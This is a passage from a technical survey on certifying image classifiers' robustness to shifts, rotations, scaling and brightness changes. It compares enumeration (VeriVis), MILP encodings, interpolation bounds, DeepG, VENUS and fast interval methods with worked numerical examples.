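Some of these counts are slightly off. If the ranges include both ends, there are 201 brightness levels and 21 × 21 = 441 shifts. The paper's introduction also gives the maximum number of rotations for 299 × 299 pixel pictures as 95,496, but its table gives 225,552. The running times support the table. VGG-19 takes 224 × 224 pictures, and 715 seconds for 95,496 of them is 7.5 milliseconds each, the same rate as for shears.

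The time depends mainly on the number of pictures and on how fast the network processes each one. VeriVis doesn't need access to the network's internals, so it can check systems that are far too large for a MILP solver. The first layer of VGG-19 alone has more than three million ReLUs. Pei and colleagues tested fifteen systems: six image classifiers, four networks that steer cars and five commercial recognition services, including those of Google and Amazon. The services charged $0.001 per picture, so checking all 95,496 rotations of a single photograph would have cost about $95. They tested the services only on transformations with fewer critical values.

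VeriVis found violations in all fifteen systems. The average number of shifts of up to 10 pixels that changed a photograph's label ranged from 19 for ResNet50 to 197 for Xception, though these averages come from only ten photographs. For brightness, VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations as a heuristic search that follows the network's gradients.

According to the paper's abstract, VeriVis verified 31.7% of the test images on average. This is the mean of four results for one classifier, MobileNet, on 100,000 images: 28.5% for median smoothing, 34.6% for erosion, 31.0% for dilation and 32.8% for reflection. It doesn't include shifts or rotations. Erosion replaces each pixel with the smallest value in its neighbourhood, and dilation replaces it with the largest. Reflection has only three critical values, so its test consists of three flipped copies of each image, and about two thirds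 of the images failed it.

### Can a list cover every transformation?

The literature disagrees about what VeriVis proves. Pei and colleagues claim that it covers every possible transformed picture. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, who had no access to the tool, describe it as a heuristic search for counterexamples that is "necessarily incomplete". The tool was unpublished until Pei and colleagues presented the work at a workshop in 2019. Mohapatra and colleagues do not discuss VeriVis, but they maintain that nobody can enumerate every value of a continuous parameter. A classifier that passes at 30° and at 30.00009° might still fail at an angle in between.

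How the software computes the transformed picture determines whether such a failure is possible. On a scale from 0 to 255, the three-pixel row is (0, 255, 102). We can shift it left by a fraction t of a pixel, with t between 0 and 1, repeating the edge pixel.

If the software rounds positions to the nearest pixel, the result is (0, 255, 102) for t below 0.5 and (255, 102, 102) for t above 0.5. Two tests then cover every t, so Pei and colleagues' claim is correct.

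With bilinear interpolation, the first pixel is 255t and the second is 255 − 153t. If the network receives these numbers unrounded, every t gives a different picture, so no list can include them all and Mohapatra and colleagues are right. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues draw the same distinction. They accept that brute force can certify a classifier in VeriVis's discrete setting, but explain that it cannot in their own, where the set of pictures is uncountable.

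In an intermediate case, the software interpolates and then rounds the values to whole numbers. As t goes from 0 to 1, the first pixel changes 255 times and the second 153 times, so there are at most 409 different pictures. For an MNIST digit that moves by up to one pixel in one direction, the same calculation gives at most 784 × 255 + 1 = 199,921 pictures, which a computer could still check. If the digit can move in both directions at once, the upper bound rises to tens of billions.

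VeriVis covers a combination of two transformations by pairing every critical value of one with every critical value of the other. This list of pairs is complete only for software that rounds after each transformation. Suppose the software instead multiplies pixel values by 1.2, adds 0.4 and only then rounds. Values of 0, 1 and 3 become 0, 2 and 4. If it rounded after each step, no contrast factor and brightness change could produce this result. The 0 would have to stay 0, which rules out any brightness change, and a factor that turns 1 into 2 turns 3 into at least 5.

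Kouvaros and Lomuscio's criticism is right for interpolated pictures with unrounded values. But their own shift encoding sums over all the shifts in the range, so it only works for finite ranges, and for these, enumeration is just as complete as a MILP. They were milder in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024), co-written with Batten, Zheng and colleagues, where they credit Pei and colleagues with making verification possible by discretising the transformations, and say that continuous ranges do not allow it.

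In *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, Pei, Wang and colleagues name two cases that their tool VeriVis cannot handle: networks that take continuous inputs, such as the speed of an approaching aircraft, and discrete sets of inputs that are too large to list. For pixel noise of a single grey level on an MNIST digit, they put the number of possible pictures at up to 2⁷⁸⁴. They built another tool, ReluVal, which computes bounds on the network's output instead of testing pictures one by one.

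### When a MILP is worth the cost

For whole-pixel shifts or whole-number scalings alone, a MILP has no advantage over running the network on every picture. It becomes useful when a shift is combined with continuous unknowns such as μ and ν. Enumeration cannot settle such a case if pixel values are real numbers, and even if they are whole numbers, the finite list of pictures can be far too long to check. For one photograph, the 400 shifts, 200 brightness levels and 32,512 contrast factors in the table combine to give 2.6 billion pictures, which VGG-19 would take about seven months to classify. In a MILP, the same brightness and contrast ranges add only two continuous unknowns and their products with the shift variables.

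Even then, a verifier can solve a separate program for each shift, with only μ and ν as unknowns for the transformation. In the example with the labels "A" and "B", this gives three programs. The one for t = 1 tests whether 1.4μ can exceed 1.5, which it does for any μ above about 1.07. Each program is smaller, contains no products and can run on a separate processor. A single large program is faster only if the solver can rule out many shifts together.

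Either way, the network must be small enough for a MILP solver. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues note in *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) that even Batten and colleagues' later method, which also uses a MILP solver, is hard to scale to large networks. Enumeration can still prove that a network the size of VGG-19 is robust to whole-pixel shifts, but proving robustness over a joint range of shifts and continuous colour changes requires a verifier that propagates bounds.

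## Shifts by fractions of a pixel

Camera movement rarely shifts an image by a whole number of pixels. Software usually computes fractional shifts with bilinear interpolation, which gives linear equations for a shift along one axis but adds a product of unknowns for a diagonal shift.

### A weighted average of four pixels

Suppose a point lies a fraction s of the way from one column of pixels to the next and a fraction t of the way from one row to the next. If the four pixels around it have the values a (upper left), b (upper right), c (lower left) and d (lower right), bilinear interpolation gives it the value

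(1 − s)(1 − t)a + s(1 − t)b + (1 − s)t·c + st·d.

The four weights are never negative and add up to 1. For s = 0.5 and t = 0.25 they are 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125, so pixel values of 0.2, 0.6, 1 and 0.4 give 0.475.

Now take the row (0, 1, 0.4) and move it to the right by t, with t between 0 and 1 and black padding. Each new pixel is 1 − t times its old value plus t times its left neighbour's:

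- y₁ = 0
- y₂ = 1 − t
- y₃ = 0.4 + 0.6t

These equations are linear in one unknown, like those for brightness. If the row can also move to the left, t runs from −1 to 1 and the slopes change at t = 0, because each pixel then mixes with its right neighbour instead. A single ReLU, r = ReLU(t), handles the change:

- y₁ = −t + r
- y₂ = 1 + 0.6t − 1.6r
- y₃ = 0.4 + 0.4t + 0.2r

Every pixel's slope changes at the same t, so one binary variable is enough for an image of any size. Shifts of up to k pixels along one axis have 2k − 1 such changes and need one binary variable for each. For k = 3, that is five binary variables, compared with seven for listing the whole-pixel shifts along the same axis.

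Between two bends, the picture moves along a straight line in the space of all images. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm that divides such a line into pieces on which the network is exactly linear. On each piece, the margin over any rival class is smallest at one of the ends. Comparing the scores at the ends of every piece therefore shows, without a MILP solver, whether the classification stays the same throughout a one-axis shift.

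The padding rule also affects fractional shifts. *TSS* (2020), which presents another certification method, defines interpolation for its rotations and scalings so that every point outside the grid has the value 0. If a shift followed this rule, moving the row left by 0.01 would change the last pixel from 0.4 to 0, because its source point would lie just outside the grid. Adding black pixels around the picture before interpolating gives 0.396 and keeps the equations above valid.

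When an image shifts along both axes instead of one, its pixel values depend on the product of the two shifts. If a white pixel on a black background moves right by s and down by t, its original position has the value (1 − s)(1 − t) = 1 − s − t + st. As with two contrast changes in a row, linear constraints cannot express this product exactly.

### Noise in place of interpolation

Kouvaros and Lomuscio chose not to encode interpolation. They write that a MILP can express it, but that their own implementations had shown that it needs too many binary variables for the verifier to handle. They don't describe these implementations. They may have listed the fractional shifts and given each one a binary variable. In steps of a tenth of a pixel, shifts of up to one pixel in each direction would then need 441 binary variables, compared with nine for whole pixels.

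Instead, they place a perturbation layer between the whole-pixel shift and the classifier. The layer allows every image in a pixel-noise ball of fixed radius ρ around the shifted picture, and encoding it takes no binary variables. They also see the extra images as an advantage, because if ρ is large enough, the layer includes the result of every interpolation rule, and a certificate then covers more than bilinear interpolation alone.

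Kouvaros and Lomuscio propose the variance of the image, the average squared difference between the pixels and their mean, as a large enough bound on the noise. For the row (0, 1, 0.4) this is about 0.169. Suppose a classifier answers "A" if some pixel exceeds 0.8 and "B" otherwise. The original row and the row shifted by one pixel, (0, 0, 1), both contain a pixel of value 1, which noise of at most 0.169 cannot lower below 0.831. The verifier therefore certifies the label "A" for shifts between 0 and 1. But a shift of half a pixel gives (0, 0.5, 0.7), which the classifier labels "B".

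The proposed radius can therefore produce a false certificate, and the shortfall can be much worse in larger pictures. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the variance is at most 0.25, and it is about 0.0013 for a 28 × 28 picture that is black except for one white pixel. Shifting this picture diagonally by half a pixel spreads the white pixel over four pixels of 0.25 each. To reproduce that result from any whole-pixel shift, noise has to lower the white pixel by at least 0.75, which is nearly 600 times the variance.

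Using a scale from 0 to 255 doesn't help, because it multiplies pixel differences by 255 but the variance by 255². The single white pixel would then need a radius of 191, while the variance is 83. A half-black, half-white picture would have a variance of 16,256, and a ball of that radius contains every possible picture.

Perhaps "variance" here loosely means the largest difference between neighbouring pixels. A radius of that size is sufficient, since an average of four values cannot differ from any of them by more than the largest difference among them. For pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.75 always covers bilinear interpolation, because the nearest whole-pixel shift has a weight of at least 0.25.

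Certification becomes pointless once the radius ρ reaches 0.5, because the ball around every picture then contains the uniform grey picture in which all pixels are 0.5. The classifier gives this grey picture one label, say "3", so no sound verifier can certify a picture with any other label. Even a shift along one axis can require such a radius, because moving a sharp edge between black and white by half a pixel produces pixels of 0.5.

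### What a small radius costs

A small ρ excludes some of the shifted pictures but still allows noise that no shift produces. Take a classifier that answers "A" if the last two pixels of the row add up to at least 0.9. When (0, 1, 0.4) moves right by t, their sum is 1.4 − 0.4t, which never falls below 1, so the classifier is robust. But with ρ = 0.169, the radius that wrongly certified the first classifier, the solver can darken (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 0.831) and wrongly report a violation.

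The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that the classifier receives exactly the shifted picture, which is true only if ρ = 0. The verifier is incomplete for any positive ρ.

Duong, Nguyen and colleagues show how much difference such a layer can make in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*. They apply a range of blur kernels to a picture and then allow noise of up to 0.04 on every pixel. On 300 problems with kernels based on horizontal motion blur, α,β-CROWN found 120 counterexamples without the noise and 206 with it. They regard the extra counterexamples as weaknesses that narrower checks miss. This is reasonable if a camera produces both blur and noise, but a counterexample that depends on noise is spurious for a user who only wants to know about blur or shifts.

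Kouvaros and Lomuscio later moved away from the noise layer. With Batten and colleagues, they describe using such a ball for geometric changes as a loose over-approximation. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, which they also co-wrote, states that a large enough ball might contain the transformed images, but that the resulting bounds are too loose to prove robustness.

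### Four weights shared by all pixels

A much smaller over-approximation follows from the bilinear formula, by a derivation that the 2018 paper does not contain. In a shift, s and t are the same for every pixel, so the four weights are too. We can therefore apply the formula to whole pictures. Let P₀₀ be the original, P₁₀ the original moved one pixel to the right, P₀₁ the original moved one pixel down, and P₁₁ the original moved both ways. A shift by s to the right and t down gives

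w₀₀P₀₀ + w₁₀P₁₀ + w₀₁P₀₁ + w₁₁P₁₁,

with these weights:

- w₀₀ = (1 − s)(1 − t)
- w₁₀ = s(1 − t)
- w₀₁ = (1 − s)t
- w₁₁ = st

For example, a shift of 0.3 to the right and 0.5 down mixes the four pictures with weights 0.35, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.15.

The verifier can compute the four pictures in advance, using the same padding as the real software. To get linear constraints, we drop the four formulas for the weights and require only that the weights are at least 0 and add up to 1. Every true shift satisfies these constraints, so the verifier stays sound. An MNIST digit needs 784 equations and no binary variables. Only three of the weights can vary freely, compared with 784 independent unknowns in the noise layer.

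This description covers one grid cell, where the shift in each direction is between 0 and 1 pixel. Shifts of up to 3 pixels either way cover 6 × 6 = 36 cells, which the verifier can check separately.

For shifts along one axis, the constraints allow exactly the weights that real shifts produce. If t = 0, only w₀₀ and w₁₀ remain, and any two non-negative numbers that add up to 1 have the form 1 − s and s. With two axes, the constraints also allow weights that no shift produces, such as w₀₀ = w₁₁ = 0.5, which average the original image with a copy shifted diagonally by one pixel. This turns a single white pixel into two pixels of 0.5, but a real diagonal shift by half a pixel gives four pixels of 0.25. If a classifier answers "two dots" when the pixels at those two positions both exceed 0.3, the averaged image is a spurious counterexample.

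The range includes the four whole-pixel shifts, so any linear constraints without binary variables that allow every shift in the range must also allow all weighted averages of those four. The four-weight set contains only these averages, so it is the smallest set that such constraints can define.

The error depends on the picture. For any allowed weights, the matching shift is s = w₁₀ + w₁₁ and t = w₀₁ + w₁₁, and w₁₁ differs from the true product st by at most 0.25. A pixel is therefore wrong by at most 0.25 × |a − b − c + d|. This bound is 0 where the brightness is uniform or changes at a steady rate, 0.25 next to a single white pixel, and 0.5 in a black-and-white chequerboard.

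Splitting the cell reduces the error quickly. If we halve the ranges of s and t, we get four smaller squares, each with its own four corner pictures, which the verifier computes by interpolation. The largest error in w₁₁ falls from 0.25 to 0.0625. This one split is enough in the "two dots" example, because the two pixels cannot both exceed 0.25 in any of the four squares.

Splitting also restores completeness, unless two of the classifier's scores are exactly equal somewhere in the range of shifts. When the solver returns a set of weights, the verifier can calculate s and t and run the classifier on the real shifted picture. If the label changes, the counterexample is real. If not, the verifier splits that square again. The scores change continuously with the picture, so without such a tie, the remaining error is too small to matter once the squares are small enough. With the noise layer,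 splitting the range does not help if ρ stays the same.

A contrast change can be added without further approximation. Multiplying the shifted picture by μ multiplies all four weights by μ, so we can treat each μw as a single unknown. If μ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the four new unknowns must each be at least 0 and their sum must lie between 0.8 and 1.2. A brightness change adds one more unknown, ν. As before, clipping would need extra ReLUs.

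### Published methods that come close

The linear layer that Brückner and Lomuscio use for blur works for any kernel whose entries are linear functions of some unknowns, so it also covers shifts along one axis. The kernel for a shift to the right by t has 1 − t in the centre, t to the left of it and 0 everywhere else.

Duong and colleagues give a formula that also covers the two-axis case. It mixes several fixed kernels with non-negative weights that add up to at most 1, and gives the rest of the weight to the kernel that leaves the picture unchanged. Using the three kernels that move a picture right, down and diagonally by one pixel produces exactly the four-weight set. Duong and colleagues apply the formula to motion blur and find it too restrictive, because the kernel's entries can only change together, so they prefer to give each entry its own variable. This would be harmful for shifts,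 because four independent weights between 0 and 1 could all be 0, and the classifier would then have to recognise a digit in a black picture.

*Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2020) lets every pixel move by its own amount instead of moving them all together. In one of its examples, pixels can move by up to half a pixel, so one pixel's value can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.25 and another's from 0.25 to 0.75. Extra constraints limit how differently neighbouring pixels can move. Such a certificate also covers warped pictures, so it is stronger than one for shifts and harder to obtain.

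### Interpolated shifts and real ones

All of these encodings describe what software does to a stored picture. A bilinear shift by half a pixel also blurs the picture, which a real camera movement need not do. The network in *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) is guaranteed by design to be invariant to fractional shifts, but not to those made by bilinear interpolation. In a test with bilinear shifts of up to 8 pixels, it was not perfectly invariant, although on the finest grid of shifts it still beat the other networks by more than 4%.

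If an object is smaller than a pixel, its exact position affects the picture in a way that interpolation cannot reproduce. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) studies an airborne system that detects wildfires from so far away that a new fire covers less than one pixel. The sensor's optics spread the fire's light over a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. The manufacturer supplies a nonlinear function that calculates this patch from the fire's position within the central pixel and the amount of blur, which varies between sensors.

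Verifiers cannot process that function directly, so Refaeli and colleagues train a small neural network to imitate it and place it in front of the detector. The verifier then has to prove that the detector's score stays above the alarm threshold for all values of two coordinates, the blur and the fire's intensity. This proof was substantially harder than their other task, in which only the intensity varied and every case took less than five minutes. Because the proof is about the imitation, it applies to the real sensor only if the small network's errors are too small to affect the result.

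### Why the four weights fail for rotation

Shared weights require every pixel to move by the same amount, which is not what happens in a rotation. In the formula that Cohen and colleagues use, a pixel at position (x, y) relative to the centre takes its value from the point

(x cos θ + y sin θ, −x sin θ + y cos θ).

With θ = 2°, the source point of a pixel 10 places to the right of the centre is 0.35 pixels away vertically. The distance is 0.17 for a pixel 5 places to the right, and 0.35 in the opposite direction for one 10 places to the left. Each pixel therefore has its own s, t and four weights, and no mixture of a few shifted pictures produces the rotated one. Rescaling, by 1.1 for example, causes the same problem because pixels far from the fixed point move further than those near it.

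If every pixel had its own four weights, each pixel could take any value between the smallest and largest of its neighbours, regardless of the other pixels' values. Mziou-Sallami and Adjed's method for blur failed because it treats pixels this way. The pixels of a rotated picture all depend on the same angle θ, and later methods preserve this dependence by bounding each pixel's value with linear functions of θ.

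## Linear bounds on the value of a moving pixel

As a picture rotates, the value of each pixel changes with the angle and can be drawn as a curve. In 2019 Balunović and colleagues built DeepG, a system that encloses each curve between two straight lines and passes the lines to a verifier. It covers rotation, scaling, shear, shifts and combinations of them. The enclosure is inexact because it also contains pictures that no transformation produces.

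### Three ways to enclose a curve

The white pixel from the previous section provides a simple curve. Let it move right and down by the same fraction t of a pixel, with t between 0 and 1. The pixel at its old position then has the value x₁ = (1 − t)², and the pixel diagonally below has the value x₂ = t². These are three possible enclosures for x₁:

- An interval: 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1
- One line on each side: 0.75 − t ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 − t
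- Two lines below and one above: x₁ ≥ 0.9375 − 1.5t, x₁ ≥ 0.4375 − 0.5t and x₁ ≤ 1 − t

The line 0.75 − t touches the curve at t = 0.5, and the two lower lines in the last enclosure touch it at 0.25 and 0.75. Replacing t with 1 − t gives the bounds for x₂. Every line is valid over the whole range, so a program can contain all of them without binary variables.

Suppose a classifier answers "dot" if 2x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.55. For real shifts this sum never falls below 2/3, so the classifier is robust. Whether a verifier can prove it depends on the enclosure:

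| Enclosure | Area around the curve of x₁ | Smallest value of 2x₁ + x₂ | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 1 | 0 | no |
| One line on each side | 0.25 | 0.25 | no |
| The same, with pixels limited to 0–1 | 0.219 | 0.5 | no |
| Two lines below, one above | 0.1875 | 0.5625 | yes |

The interval fails because it drops t, so both pixels can be black at once. The lines prevent this by keeping t as a shared unknown. However, with one line on each side and no limit on the pixel values, the solver can still return x₁ = −0.25, which is not a possible pixel value. With the limit, the optimum is t = 0.75 with the pixels at 0 and 0.5. In the real picture at t = 0.75, the pixels are 0.0625 and 0.5625 and the classifier's sum is 0.6875, so the solver's solution is a spurious counterexample.

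Adding more lines would bring the smallest sum closer to 2/3. But the area can never fall below 1/6, because the region allowed by linear constraints without binary variables always includes the straight line between the two ends of the curve.

### How DeepG finds a line

The best lines for (1 − t)² are easy to find by hand. The curve of a rotated pixel is more complicated because it involves sines and cosines and has a kink wherever the source point crosses into a new square of four pixels. DeepG finds its lines by sampling and then corrects them, as the following steps show for the lower line of x₁.

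To fit a line to the curve, DeepG first picks parameter values at random. If it picks t = 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the curve's values are 0.81, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.01. A linear program then finds the slope and intercept of the line that is never above a sample and has the smallest average distance from the samples. The result is 0.76 − t, which passes through the two middle samples.

**Bound the dip between the samples.** The gap between the curve and this line is

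r(t) = (1 − t)² − (0.76 − t) = t² − t + 0.24.

The gap r is 0 at t = 0.4 and t = 0.6 and negative in between, so the line is not yet a valid bound. To limit how far the curve can dip below the line, DeepG uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the gap changes by at most L times the change in t. The slope of r is 2t − 1, so L = 1 is valid on the whole range. On any interval, the gap is therefore at least its value at the centre minus L times half the interval's width. For the whole range this gives −0.01 − 0.5 = −0.51, which is far too pessimistic.

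Smaller intervals give better bounds. If we cut the range into ten parts, the part from 0.4 to 0.5 has a gap of −0.0075 at its centre, and the slope on that part is at most 0.2 in size. The bound is −0.0075 − 0.2 × 0.05 = −0.0175. The part from 0.5 to 0.6 gives the same bound, and the others give higher ones.

Lowering the line by 0.0175 gives 0.7425 − t, which is below the curve for every t from 0 to 1. The best possible lower bound with this slope is 0.75 − t.

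DeepG repeatedly splits the part with the worst bound, instead of using ten equal parts, until the bound is within a chosen tolerance of a value that the gap actually reaches. This is also branch-and-bound, but over the transformation's parameters rather than the network's ReLUs. The curve has no slope at its kinks, but Batten and colleagues prove that the largest slope at the other points is a valid Lipschitz constant. They compute it separately for each square of four pixels that the source point can reach.

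Balunović and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a pixel in a rotated digit, for angles φ from 0 to π/4 (45°). The pixel's sampled values at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44, and the fitted line is 1.07 − 0.9φ. At φ = 0 this line is at 1.07, above any possible pixel value, so it needs lowering. The search returns a dip of 0.08 below the line, and DeepG adds its tolerance of 0.02, which lowers the line to 0.97 − 0.9φ.

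If several parameters vary, the curve becomes a surface and the line becomes a plane with one slope per parameter. These parameters can include contrast and brightness, although DeepG's formula, like the 2018 encoding, leaves out clipping. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* extends Lipschitz optimisation to camera movements.

Balunović and colleagues prove that with enough samples and a small enough tolerance, DeepG's planes come as close as desired to the ones with the smallest average gap. In practice the tolerance matters more than the number of samples. For rotations of up to 2° combined with scaling of up to 5%, DeepG certified 54.8% of the images with 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.1. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 raised this to 96.5% and took only a tenth of a second longer. With 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001, DeepG certified 98.2%, but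 computing the planes took 46 seconds instead of 1.2.

### One bound for the whole transformation

A verifier could instead bound each operation in the formula separately, including the sine, the products and the interpolation. Each bound adds some slack, which carries into the next operation's bound. To measure the effect, Balunović and colleagues implemented this approach with linear bounds and compared it with intervals and with DeepG. The table shows the percentage of MNIST images that each method certified.

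| Range | Intervals | Linear bounds on each operation | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts of up to 0.25 pixels | 0 | 14 | 90 |
| Scaling by up to 4% | 0 | 23 | 75 |
| Shear of up to 10% | 0 | 12 | 38 |

In its main tests, DeepG also divided larger ranges into pieces. It certified 87.8% of MNIST digits for rotations of up to 30° either way, compared with 7.1% for intervals. For shifts of up to 2 pixels in both directions, the figures were 77% and 0%, and for CIFAR-10 pictures rotated by up to 10°, they were 87.8% and 28.4%. These percentages count only correctly classified images. Later papers often count all test images, and so report DeepG's result for CIFAR-10 rotations as 65%.

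DeepG certified far more digits when the network had been trained for the task. For shifts of up to 2 pixels, it certified 12% with standard training, 46.5% with training on randomly shifted digits, and 77% with both that and training against pixel noise. Noise training helps because the verifier must show that the network also classifies the extra pictures in the enclosure correctly, and these differ from the real ones by something like noise.

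DeepG also worked on larger networks, though slowly. For a residual network with 312,000 units and rotations of up to 2°, it certified 91.1% of the images, compared with 1.3% for intervals. Computing the lines took about 25 seconds per image, and the verifier then took almost nine minutes.

### More lines per pixel

Batten and colleagues add a second line where one line fits badly. They find the sample at which the curve is furthest from the line that bounds it on the opposite side, divide the range there, and fit one line to the samples in each part. Both lines must stay on the correct side of all the samples. For (1 − t)², the division point is t = 0.5. The extra line helps most if the curve has a single sharp bend. If it has many, the two lines end up with nearly the same slope.

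The experiments compared one line with two on three networks, using the verifier VENUS, 50 random MNIST images and a limit of 30 minutes per image. Each range was a single piece. The table shows the results for a two-layer fully connected network and a convolutional network, as percentages of the images. "Falsified" means VENUS reported a counterexample, and the remaining images ran out of time.

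| Network | Range | Certified, one line | Certified, two lines | Falsified, one line | Falsified, two lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer | Rotation 5° | 26 | 28 | 74 | 72 |
| Two-layer | Shear 0.2 | 20 | 26 | 80 | 74 |
| Two-layer | Scaling 1.1 | 24 | 24 | 76 | 76 |
| Two-layer | Translation 0.1 | 16 | 16 | 84 | 84 |
| Convolutional | Rotation 10° | 20 | 48 | 2 | 0 |
| Convolutional | Shear 0.2 | 18 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
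| Convolutional | Scaling 1.3 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Convolutional | Translation 0.15 | 0 | 32 | 2 | 0 |

 

For the convolutional network, adding the second line at least doubled the number of certificates and cut the average time by 28% for rotation, 33% for shear, 5% for scaling and 21% for translation. The extra constraints make each linear program larger, but the tighter enclosure lets VENUS finish sooner.

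VENUS could certify almost nothing for a six-layer fully connected network, but it reported far more counterexamples with two lines than with one, for example 68% instead of 16% for shear. The gain must come from speed, since most of the cases with one line ran out of time. Batten and colleagues attribute it to the tighter bounds, but a tighter enclosure cannot contain more counterexamples, because every picture in it also lies in the looser one.

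The size of the translations is unclear. Batten and colleagues give no unit and refer to the DeepG paper for definitions. That paper measures translations in pixels, so 0.15 would be less than a sixth of a pixel. But they may not follow its notation here, since they don't for scaling, where they use 1.3 as a factor and the DeepG paper would take it to mean 1.3%. If 0.15 is a fraction of the image's width, it amounts to 4.2 pixels. The comparison between 0% and 32% is fair under either reading, but readers cannot tell from it how large a shift the network withstands.

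### Counterexamples that may not exist

With one line, VENUS falsified 80% of the shear cases for the two-layer network, and with two lines it certified 26%. These add up to 106%, so if both runs used the same 50 images, at least three images were falsified with one line and certified with two. The counterexamples for those images were spurious, because a real counterexample lies in both enclosures and would have prevented the certificate. The rotation results add up to 102%, which implies at least one more such case.

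The solver guarantees only that the reported counterexamples, which Batten and colleagues call "valid", lie in the enclosure. VENUS is complete, and it settled all 50 cases for the two-layer network in every row of the table, but it is complete only for the enclosure it is given. "Falsified" here means that some image between the linear bounds gets another label, whether or not a transformation can produce that image.

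More of the reported counterexamples may be spurious than these sums show. In the DeepG tests, random shifts of up to 2 pixels in both directions changed the label of 52% of the digits for a network with standard training. If a translation of 0.1 meant a tenth of a pixel, it would be unlikely to actually change the label of 84% of the digits for the two-layer network.

A verifier can check a counterexample with a single run of the network. The solver's solution includes a value for the angle or shift, so the verifier can apply that transformation to the original image and classify the result. If the label changes, the counterexample is real. If not, the case is still undecided, and the verifier can divide the range of angles or shifts and try again.

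### How much the solver contributes

Batten and colleagues also ran two of DeepG's own benchmarks, with the range divided into pieces as in the original tests.

| Benchmark | DeepG | VENUS, one line | VENUS, two lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 87.8% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° and shear up to 2% | 54.2% | 65.0% | 66.0% |

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 comes from the change of verifier. DeepG's verifier propagates linear bounds, whereas VENUS solves the network exactly. VENUS can also limit the pixels to valid values, which doubled the smallest sum in the "dot" example. The second line adds only one percentage point, because curves are almost straight on short pieces.

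The CIFAR-10 figures may not refer to the same images. DeepG's 54.2% is 39 out of 72 correctly classified images, and no whole number out of 72 gives 65.0% or 66.0%.

### Splitting the range

On a piece of width h, the tightest pair of parallel lines around (1 − t)² is h²/4 apart. Using ten pieces instead of one therefore reduces the gap from 0.25 to 0.0025. An interval's width shrinks much more slowly, roughly in proportion to h. With ten pieces, the widest interval is still 0.19, and it takes 800 pieces to reduce it to 0.0025. Near a kink in the curve, the lines lose some of this advantage.

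Each piece needs its own enclosure and verifier run, and the numbers of pieces for each parameter multiply, as they did for colour changes. Dividing shifts of up to 2 pixels in both directions into steps of 0.05 gives 80 × 80 = 6,400 pieces. Batten and colleagues call splitting "extremely expensive" and concentrate on certifying as much as possible with a single piece. Two other groups instead reduced the computation per piece enough to process thousands of them.

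### Fast intervals and networks trained for them

Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, returned to intervals. Their Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) computes them on a graphics processor. The source points and interpolation weights depend on the transformation and the picture's size, but not on the pixel values, so FGV computes the weights once and reuses them for every picture. It also skips the weights that are 0, which are typically more than 99% of the total.

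In one example, a 3 × 3 picture is enlarged or shrunk by up to 2%, and a corner pixel has the value 0.55. The corner pixel's own weight lies between 0.96 and 1, its two nearest neighbours have weights of up to 0.02, and the centre pixel's weight is at most 0.0004. Adding the weighted pixel values gives an interval from 0.53 to 0.57. The true value never exceeds 0.55, but the upper bound is higher because interval arithmetic lets all the weights reach their maximum at once.

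Such loose bounds are often useless for an ordinary network, so Yang and colleagues train the network to suit them. Their method, Certified Geometric Training (CGT), picks a random parameter value θ for each batch of training pictures and a small interval around it. FGV computes the pixel intervals, and interval arithmetic carries them through the network. This yields worst-case scores: the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for all the others. Training then minimises

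κ × (error on the picture transformed by θ) + (1 − κ) × (error with the worst-case scores).

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 0.5, while the interval around θ grows from zero to its final size. Because θ changes from batch to batch, the network gradually becomes robust on small intervals throughout the range.

For MNIST rotations of up to 30°, FGV certified 94.2% of all 10,000 test images on the trained network, taking 0.00045 seconds per image. DeepG, with its own network, certified 86 of 100 images, taking 19 seconds per image. The paper's largest speed-up, a factor of about 42,600, comes from this comparison, so it reflects different networks as well as different verifiers. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, both approaches certified 65 of the same 100 images, and FGV was 168 times as fast.

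Yang and colleagues also trained a network that estimates a car's steering angle from a camera image. Its average error was 5.36°, and FGV proved that its average worst-case error under rotations of up to 2° is at most 8.05°. For a network without this training, the bounds allowed every angle from −90° to 90°.

The method's success depends heavily on how the network was trained. Cohen and colleagues ran FGV on DeepG's CIFAR-10 network, which had not been trained with CGT. For rotations of up to 10°, FGV certified at most 23% of the images, and pieces of two millionths of a degree gave no better result than pieces ten times as large. In exact arithmetic, FGV should be able to certify every image that is robust by a clear margin if the pieces are small enough. But at two millionths of a degree, the pixel intervals are almost as narrow as the rounding error of 32-bit numbers, which may explain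 why the smaller pieces did not help.

### Super-DeepG

Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, kept DeepG's lines but rewrote the calculations for graphics processors. Their 2026 tool, Super-DeepG, replaces the linear program with a direct formula. The best line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise it could move closer to all of them. The average gap between the line and the samples depends only on the line's height at the mean of the sampled parameter values. For each sample, Super-DeepG therefore finds the slopes that keep a line through it below the other samples, and chooses the slope that makes the line highest at the mean. It then keeps the best of these lines.

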